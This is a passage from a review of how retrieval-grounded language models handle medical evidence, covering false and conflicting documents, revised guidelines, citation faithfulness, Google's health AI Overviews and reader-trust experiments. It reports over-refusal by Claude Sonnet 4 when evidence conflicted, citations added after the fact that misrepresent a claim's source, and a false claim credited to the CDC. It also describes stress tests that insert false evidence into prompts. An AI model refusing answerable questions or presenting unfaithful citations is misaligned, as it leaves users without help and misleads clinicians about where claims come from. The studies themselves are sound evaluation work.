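|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o followed the document | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o kept its own answer | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus followed the document | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus kept its own answer | 4.2% | 58.5% |

In the remaining cases, the models gave some third answer.

The models were more likely to reject a document's figure if it was far from the answer they gave without the document. For the maximum daily dose of olanzapine in agitated adults, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg from the correct document and 45 mg from an altered one. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. The models are therefore more likely to reject a figure with a misplaced decimal point than one that is off by 50%, which a clinician might also overlook.

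Each increase of 10 percentage points in the probability a model gave its own answer also made it 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the model and subject. A model has no confident answer of its own about a hospital's local return rate, so it lacks this protection against a wrong figure in the prompt.

Developers use retrieval so that the hospital's own figure will override the model's guess. If someone has entered that figure incorrectly, the model copies the error just as readily, and the source makes it look reliable.

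The results of Wu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when obedience pays. Suppose the document is right in a share p of the conflicts where one side is right. A program that always copied the document would be correct in a share p of them. Claude Opus would be correct in

0.901p + 0.585(1 − p)

of them. The two are equal when p is about 0.86, and for GPT-4o the break-even point is about 0.77. A program that always copies the document is therefore better if the documents are right in more than about 86% of conflicts. A carefully checked cohort table should meet that standard, but an open web search might not. The estimate depends on the experiment's mix of small and absurd errors. If real errors are mostly small, the models would resist fewer of them, and copying would pay at a lower p.

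Wu and colleagues also tried a correction that runs the model with and without the document, adjusts for the higher confidence that documents generally produce, and keeps the more probable answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a wrong document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but errors from ignoring a right one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The correction could only do harm for a local statistic, because the model cannot know the figure without the document.

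### Do newer models resist false evidence?

Newer models can still be easy to mislead. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction. The paper also suggests that older studies disagreed because they presented false information in different ways. In one, models kept their own answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a document. In another, models followed the false evidence 96% of the time when it was a fluent passage written to support the false answer.

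Models also reason less accurately from documents that mix true and false statements. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced some or all of the real names in documents with invented ones and asked models to reason from them. Accuracy fell for all three models in the main comparison, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the share of replaced names rose toward half, then partly recovered as the documents became wholly fictitious. Explanation prompts often contain a similar mixture of textbook facts that the model has learned and local figures or cut-offs that it has not.

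In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about the results of medical trials and replaced the real treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a nonsense word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. A model might read that heroin or a SIM card improved patients' health. All nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the evidence. One described the SIM card as a flat, possibly absorbable material. Even with a prompt telling the models to be skeptical, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model.

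These answers are partly defensible, because the questions asked what the trials had found, and a model that reports a trial accurately has done what the user asked. Mo and colleagues do not prescribe how models should handle every such case, but they argue that a health professional would at least question such evidence. The wording of the task may also explain why these models accepted absurd treatments while GPT-4o rejected absurd doses. A question about a drug's maximum dose is about the drug itself rather than what a document reports, and GPT-4o already had its own answer to that question.

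### Sources that disagree with each other

A search can also return documents that contradict each other. For *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) collected 920 pairs of documents that gave opposite answers to yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. The answer supported by scientific evidence counted as correct. The researchers told the models to answer only from the documents.

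| Documents in the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% |
| Right one only | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Wrong one only | 64.5% | 42.3% |
| Both, right one first | 94.5% | 83.3% |
| Both, wrong one first | 81.1% | 78.8% |

With only the wrong document, GPT-4o was right 64.5% of the time, which suggests that it often did not follow the instruction to rely on the document. With both documents, reversing their order changed its accuracy by 13 points. The dataset has only 81 distinct questions, so the exact percentages may not hold for other topics. Still, these models are too sensitive to document order, because a medical answer should not depend on the order in which a search lists its results.

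When sources conflict, reporting the disagreement is better than relying on a single source. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 identified the inconsistency and declined to answer in every task with contradictory evidence, while many other models relied on one source. But this caution also led Claude Sonnet 4 to decline 25.9% of the time when it should have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

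Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, measured how disagreement among research abstracts affects answers about 1,476 medicines. They gave five open models the abstracts that best matched each question, those that contradicted one another most, or those that contradicted one another least. They compared the answers with official Australian leaflets by counting shared words. They report that contradictory abstracts reduced this overlap by 18.2% on average, but the drop from the best-matching abstracts is only about 12% when calculated from their published scores.

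The least contradictory abstracts also reduced the average score by about 9%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from using abstracts that matched the question less well, rather than from the contradictions. Word overlap is also a poor measure of medical accuracy, because "take with food" and "do not take with food" share almost all their words. The study is a good reason to check sources for disagreement, but it is weak evidence of how much harm disagreement does.

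### Guidelines that have changed

Medical sources often conflict because a newer one has replaced an older one, and models may be especially unlikely to adopt the newer version. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that text in the prompt was least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind was a better predictor of the model's resistance to the text than how well known its subject was. Retrieval may therefore work least well for the facts that people most need it to update.

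*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 721 multiple-choice questions based on real changes to clinical guidelines. In each question, one option matched the current guideline and another matched an earlier version. Without any sources, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. All the models tended to do worse on more recent guidelines, but their accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping at the date their training data ended. A likely reason is that fewer texts have repeated the newer advice.

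Search tools did not always improve accuracy. In a separate comparison, GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set of tools but fell to 76.6% with another. In one failure that Guan and colleagues traced, the system found the correct guideline, but a web search then added other documents. The researchers think the conflict among the documents led the model to the wrong answer.

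The most thorough test puts the old and new versions of a source in the same prompt, which rules out retrieval failure. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,709 real revisions this way, including 116 changed thresholds and 169 changes to which patients a recommendation covers. An LLM judge decided whether each answer reflected the revision, was clinically correct, and included the whole revision.

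| Model | Reflected the revision | Clinically correct | Included all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of 14 models, but more than a fifth of its answers left out or misstated part of the new advice. Two clinicians who reviewed 300 answers from the study were slightly stricter than the judge. They found that 144 did not include the whole revision, and that 61 of those were clinically wrong. The other 83 may have omitted only minor details, so the 91.6% figure is a better guide than the 77.9% to the risk that GPT-5.6 Sol's answers could mislead a doctor.

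Most of these failures did not involve outdated content, which Qwen3 4B kept in only 5.9% of its answers. Other common errors were dropping an important condition, overstating or understating the strength of a recommendation, and applying a recommendation to the wrong patients. Outdated content was more common when a revision changed who was eligible (about 10%) than when it added new advice (3.0%). Telling the model to prioritize the new guideline reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% but did not significantly increase the share of answers that included the whole revision.

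A developer can avoid the conflict by removing superseded guidelines from the corpus, but the model could still omit a condition. For example, an explanation might correctly give a new blood pressure threshold without mentioning that it applies only to people with diabetes. A check that compares only the numbers would miss this omission. Zeng and colleagues found that longer recommendations were less likely to remain intact, so it may help to store each threshold as a short entry that states which patients it applies to, and have code insert the whole entry.

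### Citations added after the fact

When a model cites one version of a guideline, the citation may show only that this version agrees with the sentence, not that the model used it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to write it. If a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a retrieved page that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful.

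When a hospital changes a threshold and replaces its guideline, the generated text should change too if the language model has been copying the value from that document. If the model has been writing the value from memory and adding the citation afterward, the text may still give the old value while citing the new guideline.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built for retrieval, on questions answerable from Wikipedia. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin," and added it without context to the end of another document. They then asked the model the same question again and checked whether it cited the altered document for that phrase.

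When a phrase was added to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of the cases where it repeated the phrase. The share rose to 57% for documents it had judged relevant but not cited, and to 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The model seemed to choose its citations by matching words.

Wallat and colleagues added a phrase to documents to attract citations, and Command R+ cited the altered document in 57% of cases. The paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment does not establish that rate for ordinary citations. The added phrase could also have influenced the answer, and the test did not examine the model's internal processes. The experiment does show that Command R+ often cited documents that contained the right words but no real support. The researchers call for tests on more models.

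*Verifiable by Construction* required word-for-word quotations, which would expose a bare phrase of this kind but would not show whether the model had used the passage. An erasure test like the one Jacovi and Goldberg describe would check this more directly, and here it only requires changing the number in the source.

### One return rate in four prompts

One population figure can illustrate all these conditions. Suppose current records show that 55% of mental health patients with four or more recent emergency visits return within 30 days. The table gives a likely sentence for each version of the prompt. All the figures are invented.

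| What the prompt contains | Likely sentence | What would catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| The right rate, 55% | "Of mental health patients with four or more recent visits, 55% return within 30 days." | Nothing to catch, unless the text adds that this patient has a 55% chance |
| No rate for this group | "About 40% of such patients return within 30 days," or "Such patients usually return." | Matching numbers against the prompt catches the 40%; only a check of every claim catches "usually" |
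| The rate for all emergency patients with four or more visits, 38% | "Of patients with four or more recent visits, 38% return within 30 days." | Comparing the group in the database query with the patient's group |
| The rate from records that newer ones have replaced, 47% | "Of mental health patients with four or more recent visits, 47% return within 30 days." | Comparing the date of the figure with the date of the latest records |

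Matching numbers against the prompt would accept both the 38% and the 47%. Software can catch these errors only if every stored figure is labeled with its group and dates. The sentence should include them too. "In 2018 and 2019, 47% of mental health patients with four or more recent visits returned within 30 days" is less elegant, but it lets a clinician notice that the figure is old.

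## Observation of deployed health assistants

A range that doesn't state which patients it applies to can also mislead the public. Google's search engine often shows an AI Overview, a short answer that a language model composes from web pages, above the ordinary results. Gregory (2026), in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, reported in the Guardian that some of these answers had given false and misleading health information. Experts called one answer about liver blood tests "dangerous" and "alarming". People with serious liver disease could have concluded from it that they were healthy and skipped a follow-up appointment.

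### Normal for whom?

The Overviews listed numerical ranges for the tests. According to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026), they took no account of nationality, sex, ethnicity or age.

These factors matter because a laboratory usually sets its normal range by testing a group of healthy people and taking the middle 95% of their results. The range therefore depends on who was in the group. It also depends on the laboratory's equipment and methods, which is why a test report normally prints the laboratory's own range next to the result.

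Suppose, with invented figures, that the upper limit for a liver enzyme is 50 for men and 35 for women, and that an Overview gives a single limit of 50. A woman with a result of 42 would think it normal, although it is 20% above the limit for women. The Overview may have copied the 50 accurately from a good medical website. The reader infers the false statement, "my result is normal," which the text doesn't contain.

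Even when the range is right, readers can infer less from it than the word "normal" suggests. By definition, 5% of healthy people fall outside it on any one test. With five independent tests, 23% of healthy people (1 − 0.95⁵) would have at least one abnormal result, though the true share for liver tests is probably lower because they are related to one another. Some people with serious liver disease have results inside the range, but the range can't be used to estimate how many because it describes only healthy people.

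NEURON's borrowed thresholds have a similar fault, but its intended readers are clinicians, who have a better chance of noticing.

### What Google withdrew

Google removed the AI Overviews for two searches, one asking for the normal range for liver blood tests and the other using the term "liver function tests." Two days after the Guardian's report, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed that neither search still produced an Overview. A Google spokesperson told the Guardian that the company does not comment on individual removals and works on broad improvements. Gregory reports that the company has called AI Overviews "helpful" and "reliable."

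The withdrawal covered only some searches. According to Android Authority, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, pointed out that searching for "lft reference range" still brought up the same summaries. People can ask for a normal range in many ways, so blocking particular searches will always miss some. Checking the answer would be more thorough. Software could detect a medical range given without a population, then either ask for the reader's age and sex or direct the reader to the range on their own test report. This would be easier in a hospital system, which already holds the patient's age and sex and the name of the laboratory that ran the test.

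A general warning is a poor substitute for telling the user the relevant limit. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory criticizes Google for not displaying prominently enough its warnings that medical answers may be wrong. But a more prominent warning would not have helped the woman in the example find the limit of 35.

### Do the cited sources support the answers?

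*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about any citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user needs to decide. A list of links often shows only that the sources exist. The liver ranges failed because they did not suit the user, which is the hardest fault to detect automatically.

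Several audits have examined whether sources support the claims attached to them. One of these, SourceCheckup, compared the medical statements in language models' answers with the sources the models cited. *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarizes SourceCheckup as showing that valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even from models that used retrieval. Similarly, *Verifiable by Construction* found that exact quotations often did not fully support the claims.

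*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of AI Overviews in which one claim in nine lacked support from the cited sources. If unsupported claims occur independently, an Overview with six claims has a (8/9)⁶, or 49%, chance of being fully supported. In practice, unsupported claims probably cluster in certain answers, so the share of fully supported Overviews would be higher. The analysis covers AI Overviews in general, so the rate for health searches could be higher or lower. Some of the unsupported claims may also be true.

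*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic." This appears to be the five-chatbot audit that *When fluency outpaces provenance* criticizes for its adversarial prompts, which are questions designed to provoke bad answers. Such prompts help find weaknesses, but they can make chatbots look less accurate than they are in everyday use, so the one-fifth figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users receive a highly problematic answer.

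### A health agent with population statistics

Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Google report a more detailed evaluation in *The anatomy of a personal health agent*. They tested a research prototype that answers questions about a person's health using their blood tests, questionnaires and wearable data. They have openly released its code but do not present it as a finished product. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* describes a consumer service with a similar set of cooperating agents.

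The prototype divides the work among three agents, all built on Gemini 2 models. One analyzes the user's data, one supplies medical knowledge, and one coaches the user toward a goal. The medical agent can search the web, query the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, and retrieve population figures from Data Commons, the collection used in the 2024 experiment. It uses each result to decide what to look up next. The data agent also has a table of percentiles for daily measurements from wearables, broken down by gender and age group, so a user can learn how a reading compares with those of similar people, a comparison the liver Overviews did not offer.

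Heydari and colleagues compared the medical agent with a Gemini model that lacked the added tools and steps.

| Measure | Gemini alone | Medical agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions answered correctly | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Answers that users judged trustworthy | 38.7% | 96.9% |
| Summaries with credible citations, according to clinicians | 42.7% | 77.6% |
| Summaries that clinicians rated useful or very useful | 30% | 65% |

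The exam had more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions on hormones, the heart, fitness and sleep. The agent's gain of 1.8 points over Gemini was small. The published odds ratio of 1.67 implies that the agent corrected about 95 of Gemini's wrong answers but gave wrong answers to about 57 questions that Gemini had answered correctly on its own.

Trust rose far more than accuracy, but the two gains are not directly comparable because the 17 users who judged trustworthiness read answers to a different set of 50 questions. These users rated the two systems about equally on relevance and on how well the answers were grounded in the data. They preferred the agent's citations 77% of the time, which may explain much of the difference in trust. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of retrieval, because the agent also reasoned in several steps and could run code.

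Five physicians reviewed clinical summaries of 30 participants. They found no or minimal potential for harm in 83% of cases, mild potential in 15%, and moderate to severe potential in 2%. Since 2% of 30 summaries is less than one, the percentages must count individual physicians' ratings. If all five physicians rated every summary, 2% is three of 150 ratings, which could concern from one to three summaries. The figures also do not separate invented facts from missing warnings or bad inferences, so the 17% with at least mild potential for harm is not a rate of unsupported claims.

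The tests of the data agent are relevant to a problem in the emergency department study, where missing records could be mistaken for facts about the patient. An LLM judge, whose ratings agreed well with those of human experts, gave the agent's analysis plans 66.5% for checking whether there were enough data to support a conclusion. Gemini alone scored 5.3%. The agent's code passed 75.5% of a set of difficult tests on the first attempt and 79.0% after up to five corrections. The remaining failures could cause errors like the one in HepDecide's liver score.

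Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that searching the open web can return poor or conflicting evidence. For future versions, they recommend restricting searches to sources such as the World Health Organization and PubMed, and showing the source beside each recommendation. The restriction would exclude unreliable websites but would not ensure that a figure fits the patient, which was the problem in GPT-4o's prolactin error.

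### Patients under observation

In a separate study, a Google chatbot took the medical histories of 98 real patients while physicians watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation for any of the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six conversations.

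There were no stops in 98 conversations, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to 3.7%. For the six corrections, the interval is roughly 2% to 13%. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Taking a history also differs from explaining a risk or citing evidence. But unlike reports of public failures, the study has a count of all the conversations, including those that went well.

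### Harms without a record

Outside such studies, there may be no record of a harmful answer. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT because he wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned that he had consulted ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to explain the substitution. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they could not determine what ChatGPT had told him.

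DeVerna and colleagues point out that a conversation with a chatbot is normally visible only to the user and the company that runs the chatbot. They contrast this with older kinds of health guidance. A doctor's advice is recorded in the patient's chart. A harmful drug can lead to adverse-event reports, which together may reveal a pattern that no single doctor could see. A misleading advertisement stays visible to regulators.

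The second obstacle is that people rarely know when to complain, because a fluent, confident answer gives no sign that anything is wrong. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a symptom, they may receive a diagnosis months later and never connect the delay with the conversation.

The argument is strongest for private conversations. Journalists could expose the liver Overviews because anyone could run the same search and see the result, although even that evidence disappeared once Google removed them. The argument is weaker for hospitals, which, as DeVerna and colleagues note, already have malpractice liability, device regulation and institutional review. A hospital that explains predictions to its own clinicians can also save each explanation with its prompt, its retrieved figures and the version of the language model. If a clinician later reports a wrong return rate, staff can find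 out whether the table was wrong or the model misreported it.

For public services, DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a legal right to their own health conversations, and reports of harm to be collected and investigated as regulators do for drugs. They doubt that companies will report problems against their own interests, so they also call for independent researchers to have continuing access to deployed systems. Because this access would expose sensitive health data, they accept that the rules would have to specify who may see what. European law already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access, but the platforms have fallen well short of complying.

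### How common are the failures?

Published cases cannot show how often answers cause harm, because people report them when something has gone wrong, and no one outside the companies knows how many answers were harmless. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If one in a million of them came to serious harm, that would be 230 people a week, or about 12,000 a year. No one could tell from a handful of case reports whether the rate was that high or a hundred times lower.

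Surveys of organizations have a similar weakness. The Patient Information Forum (PIF), a British membership body for health information, reports that almost half of its members have seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their subject in AI Overviews. If each member had read 50 Overviews, an error rate of about 1.4% would be enough for half of them to have seen at least one error, but the rate would have to be about 13% if each had read only five. The survey result is consistent with either rate. PIF also reports that nearly one in ten members had evidence that misinformation from AI Overviews had affected their users.

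In November 2026, health charities used such figures to press for regulation. An open letter led by PIF asked the UK government to create safety standards for AI-generated health information. Liver UK (2026), formerly the British Liver Trust, signed it, as did Cancer Research UK and the British Heart Foundation. The signatories want answers based on trusted UK sources, information about support services, and monitoring of the effects on patient safety and health inequalities.

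Liver UK cites a finding that six in ten UK clinicians have had to correct AI-generated misinformation. This counts clinicians who have done so at least once, so it does not measure how often patients arrive with false information. Liver UK also says that more than a third of people aged 18 to 24 know someone seriously harmed by a decision based on misleading health information, but this includes information from sources other than AI. The charities also have a stake in the outcome because, according to PIF, more than six in ten have lost website traffic since the summaries appeared. PIF also worked with the Guardian on its investigation, so the newspaper's cases and the charities' complaints are not fully independent evidence.

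Requiring trusted UK sources would address the problem of advice written for another country's health system. That alone would not stop an assistant from giving a woman a British website's range for men. Monitoring could measure how often that happens if it samples ordinary answers as well as complaints and records the date and version of each system. Legal liability may give companies another reason to check. PIF reports that a German court has held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, treating them as Google's own words.

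## Experiments on readers: trust, understanding and decisions

Users trusted Google's prototype health agent far more than Gemini alone, although the agent's answers to exam questions were only slightly more accurate. A grounded explanation could affect a clinician in the same way. It is useful if it helps the clinician accept sound predictions and reject faulty ones, but if it only makes every prediction more convincing, the faulty ones will do more damage.

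### Acceptance and correctness

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), Hur and colleagues gave 63 surgeons and physicians short descriptions of patients, along with advice from a decision-support system. The clinicians saw the advice alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice most readily when it came with the clinical explanation. Clinicians who accepted more of the advice also tended to report more trust and satisfaction, and to rate the system more usable.

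The abstract does not report whether any of the advice was wrong, and higher acceptance is an improvement only if acceptance depends on whether the advice is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that the advice contradicts a clinician's first judgment in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them, while the clinician is right in the other 40.

| How the clinician responds | Advice accepted | Final judgments that are right |
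|---|---|---|
| Accepts half of the advice, right or wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Accepts 70% of the advice, right or wrong | 70 | 54 |
| Accepts 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong | 70 | 78 |

An experiment that measured only acceptance could not distinguish the last two rows. If the advice had been right in only 40 cases, and readers had accepted 70% of it instead of 50% without telling good advice from bad, correct judgments would have fallen from 50 to 46.

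In a thesis by Orlowska, clinicians saw predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in the hospital, explained with SHAP values or a decision tree. Half of the predictions were wrong, but the clinicians followed 86% of all predictions. Even if they followed every correct one, they must also have followed 72% of the wrong ones. These figures don't show how much of this reliance came from the explanations rather than from trust in the predictor. The sample was probably small too, since *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a published study from the same project, had 10 clinicians and warns against generalizing from them.

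Stated trust can fall while decisions improve. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians rated their trust 0.24 points lower when the software showed how much each feature contributed than when it showed the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat. Their trust was 0.41 points lower when it showed how well the AI performed. Yet the study found that the explained AI support made screening more accurate. Clinicians who learn how often a system is wrong have good reason to trust it less.

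Opinion surveys are therefore weak evidence of usefulness. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* surveyed 12 cardiologists who had reviewed a language model's reports, written from SHAP values, explaining a heartbeat classifier's predictions. Eleven agreed that such a report "increases trust," and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey did not test whether the reports would help them notice a misclassified heartbeat.

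*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which primary care physicians and members of the public judged medical images with the help of AI. Explanations appeared to do more harm than good in some situations, and DHInsights suggests that the mere presence of an explanation may be too persuasive.

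### What the text adds

Narrative explanations may appeal to readers partly because they are prose. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a method that measures how the prediction changes when one input is removed. Members of the public and medical students reported understanding and trusting Occlusion-1 more. But once the researchers took format into account, the only clear advantage was for Occlusion-1 in text over SHAP in a chart. The participants' preference for text over charts seems to have been stronger than their preference for one method over the other. In the experiment by Hur and colleagues, the clinical explanation was added to the SHAP plot, so the increase in acceptance could have come from what the explanation said or from participants having more to read.

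In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities. Their readers were language models, not people, and their narratives used no retrieved material, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about clinicians. The predictor forecast the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives explaining its forecasts for 60 weeks, using a method that had averaged quality scores of about 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 in an earlier study. The same two models then acted as readers and made 2,730 judgments, some with a narrative and some without, but always with the forecast and the data behind it.

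| Reader's task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would alter the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a sound forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
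| Recognize a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the drop in the last row was statistically significant. The other results are weaker evidence that narratives are useless, because some of the tasks may have been close to impossible. In the first two rows, readers had to place each error in one of four size ranges. The second-smallest range was correct for 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always chose it would have scored 48%, slightly more than the language models did with or without narratives. Even a better explanation can't help readers judge the size of an error if the data contain no information about it.

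The second experiment also had a placebo, a narrative written about a different week. The readers' average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence, whatever its content. This may be true, but the effect is small. The increase with the wrong narrative just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and in the first experiment, adding the right narrative to the same information had no significant effect on confidence.

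The experiment with corrupted data is more convincing. Lukassen and colleagues made the recent consumption figures too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season, and reran the predictor. The new narratives accurately described the SHAP values for these implausible inputs and made them sound sensible.

Out of 100 sound forecasts and 100 corrupted ones, readers without narratives would have flagged about 5 sound and 30 corrupted forecasts as unreliable. With narratives, they would have flagged about 2 and 15, missing 85% of the corrupted forecasts instead of 70%. Their flags were correct about equally often (86% without narratives and 90% with them). Readers with narratives were more willing to call any forecast reliable, as one would expect if they treated a fluent narrative as a cue to trust the forecast, but they were no worse at telling sound forecasts from corrupted ones.

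Retrieved statistics might help with this kind of failure. If the prompt had contained the household's usual consumption for the time of year, the narrative could have included a note that the inputs were far from normal. Lukassen and colleagues suggest displaying a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative, so that fluent prose cannot obscure it. They did not test either idea.

They also expect people to be more susceptible to fluent text than language models are. They cite an experiment in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations without improving how well the people and the AI performed together. That experiment did not use narratives written by a language model, but such narratives carry the same risk.

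### Can experts see through a weak explanation?

Medical expertise may not help clinicians judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four hospital specialists with at least 10 years of experience compared pairs of explanations for 50 patient episodes. Their agreement on which explanation was more faithful was slightly below chance, with a multi-rater kappa of −0.06. Kappa was 0.04 for reasoning quality and 0.18 for how well the explanation would guide action.

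This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. The researchers suggest that the language model's own medical knowledge made the comparison harder, presumably by making both explanations sound plausible. The specialists' majority votes did favor the same method as an LLM judge on all three criteria, but if each majority had been a coin toss, all three would have matched the judge one time in eight.

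A clinician who can't check whether an explanation is faithful may judge it by whether it sounds familiar. One clinician interviewed by Haas and colleagues approved of a SHAP plot because its top-ranked input, a blood marker of heart strain, was the one they would have guessed. Such a match is reassuring when the predictor is sound, but it would be just as reassuring if a language model had supplied the expected reason from its training.

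An expert who has already reached a judgment may be harder to sway. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked a senior endocrinologist to judge patients' risk of type 2 diabetes from their last two clinical notes, then to judge it again after reading a language model's explanation. The endocrinologist's judgment did not change in any of the four published cases.

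The model and the endocrinologist disagreed in two of these cases, and the endocrinologist was right both times. One explanation presented a slightly raised blood sugar reading as evidence of high triglycerides, a type of blood fat, and the endocrinologist called this inaccurate. Another described a man's risk as low because a blood sugar test was normal, despite his body mass index of 55.7. The endocrinologist thought his severe obesity and Hispanic ethnicity should have counted for more.

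Chaturvedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations do not have undue influence, but the sample is far too small to establish that. With no changes in four cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of changes extends up to 60%, and the explanation gave the endocrinologist a reason to reconsider in only two of them. A general practitioner who knew less about diabetes might have responded differently, as might anyone who saw the explanation before forming an opinion. None of the explanations used retrieved evidence, and such evidence might have made the wrong ones harder to dismiss.

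### Citations as a cue

Retrieval adds citations to an explanation, and these can raise trust even when they are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues had people ask a chatbot questions and varied the number of citations in its answers. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though this could be partly because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

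A clinician with a few minutes per patient will rarely open a guideline to check a sentence. A citation would then raise the clinician's confidence even if it did not support the claim. The expert audit of medical retrieval found that many citations do not support the claims they accompany.

Naming an authority in the text may have a similar effect, even with no link to check. When Chaturvedi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender, it sometimes wrote that "as per CDC" white Americans have a higher rate of diagnosed diabetes than other groups. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reports that they have the lowest rate. In other answers, the model correctly said that Black and Hispanic Americans have a higher rate than white Americans. A reader who saw only the false version would see a specific claim attributed to a respected source, and would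 not know that the model had contradicted it elsewhere.

Retrieving the correct rates could prevent this error, but readers would still tend to trust a claim because it names a source. Showing the cited sentence next to the claim would at least let readers check it faster than by following a link.

### Comparison with an average

Cohort statistics may also change how large a risk feels to readers. In *"If I'm better than average, then I'm ok?"* (2007), Fagerlin and colleagues asked women to imagine having a certain risk of breast cancer and being offered a pill to prevent it. They told some women that this risk was above average and others that the same risk was below average. Those told it was above average were more willing to take the pill and more likely to think that the pill would reduce their risk significantly.

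The average patient's risk should not have affected this choice. Suppose a treatment cuts a patient's risk of returning to the emergency department by a quarter. Among patients with a 40% risk, it prevents 10 returns per 100 and has the same side effects, whether the average patient's risk is 20% or 60%.

Comparisons can still be useful. A clinician who has never seen a 30-day return risk may not know whether 40% is high, and an average helps them judge. A department with only a few follow-up appointments also has to rank its patients against one another. The danger is that a comparison meant to put a risk in context can determine whether someone treats it.

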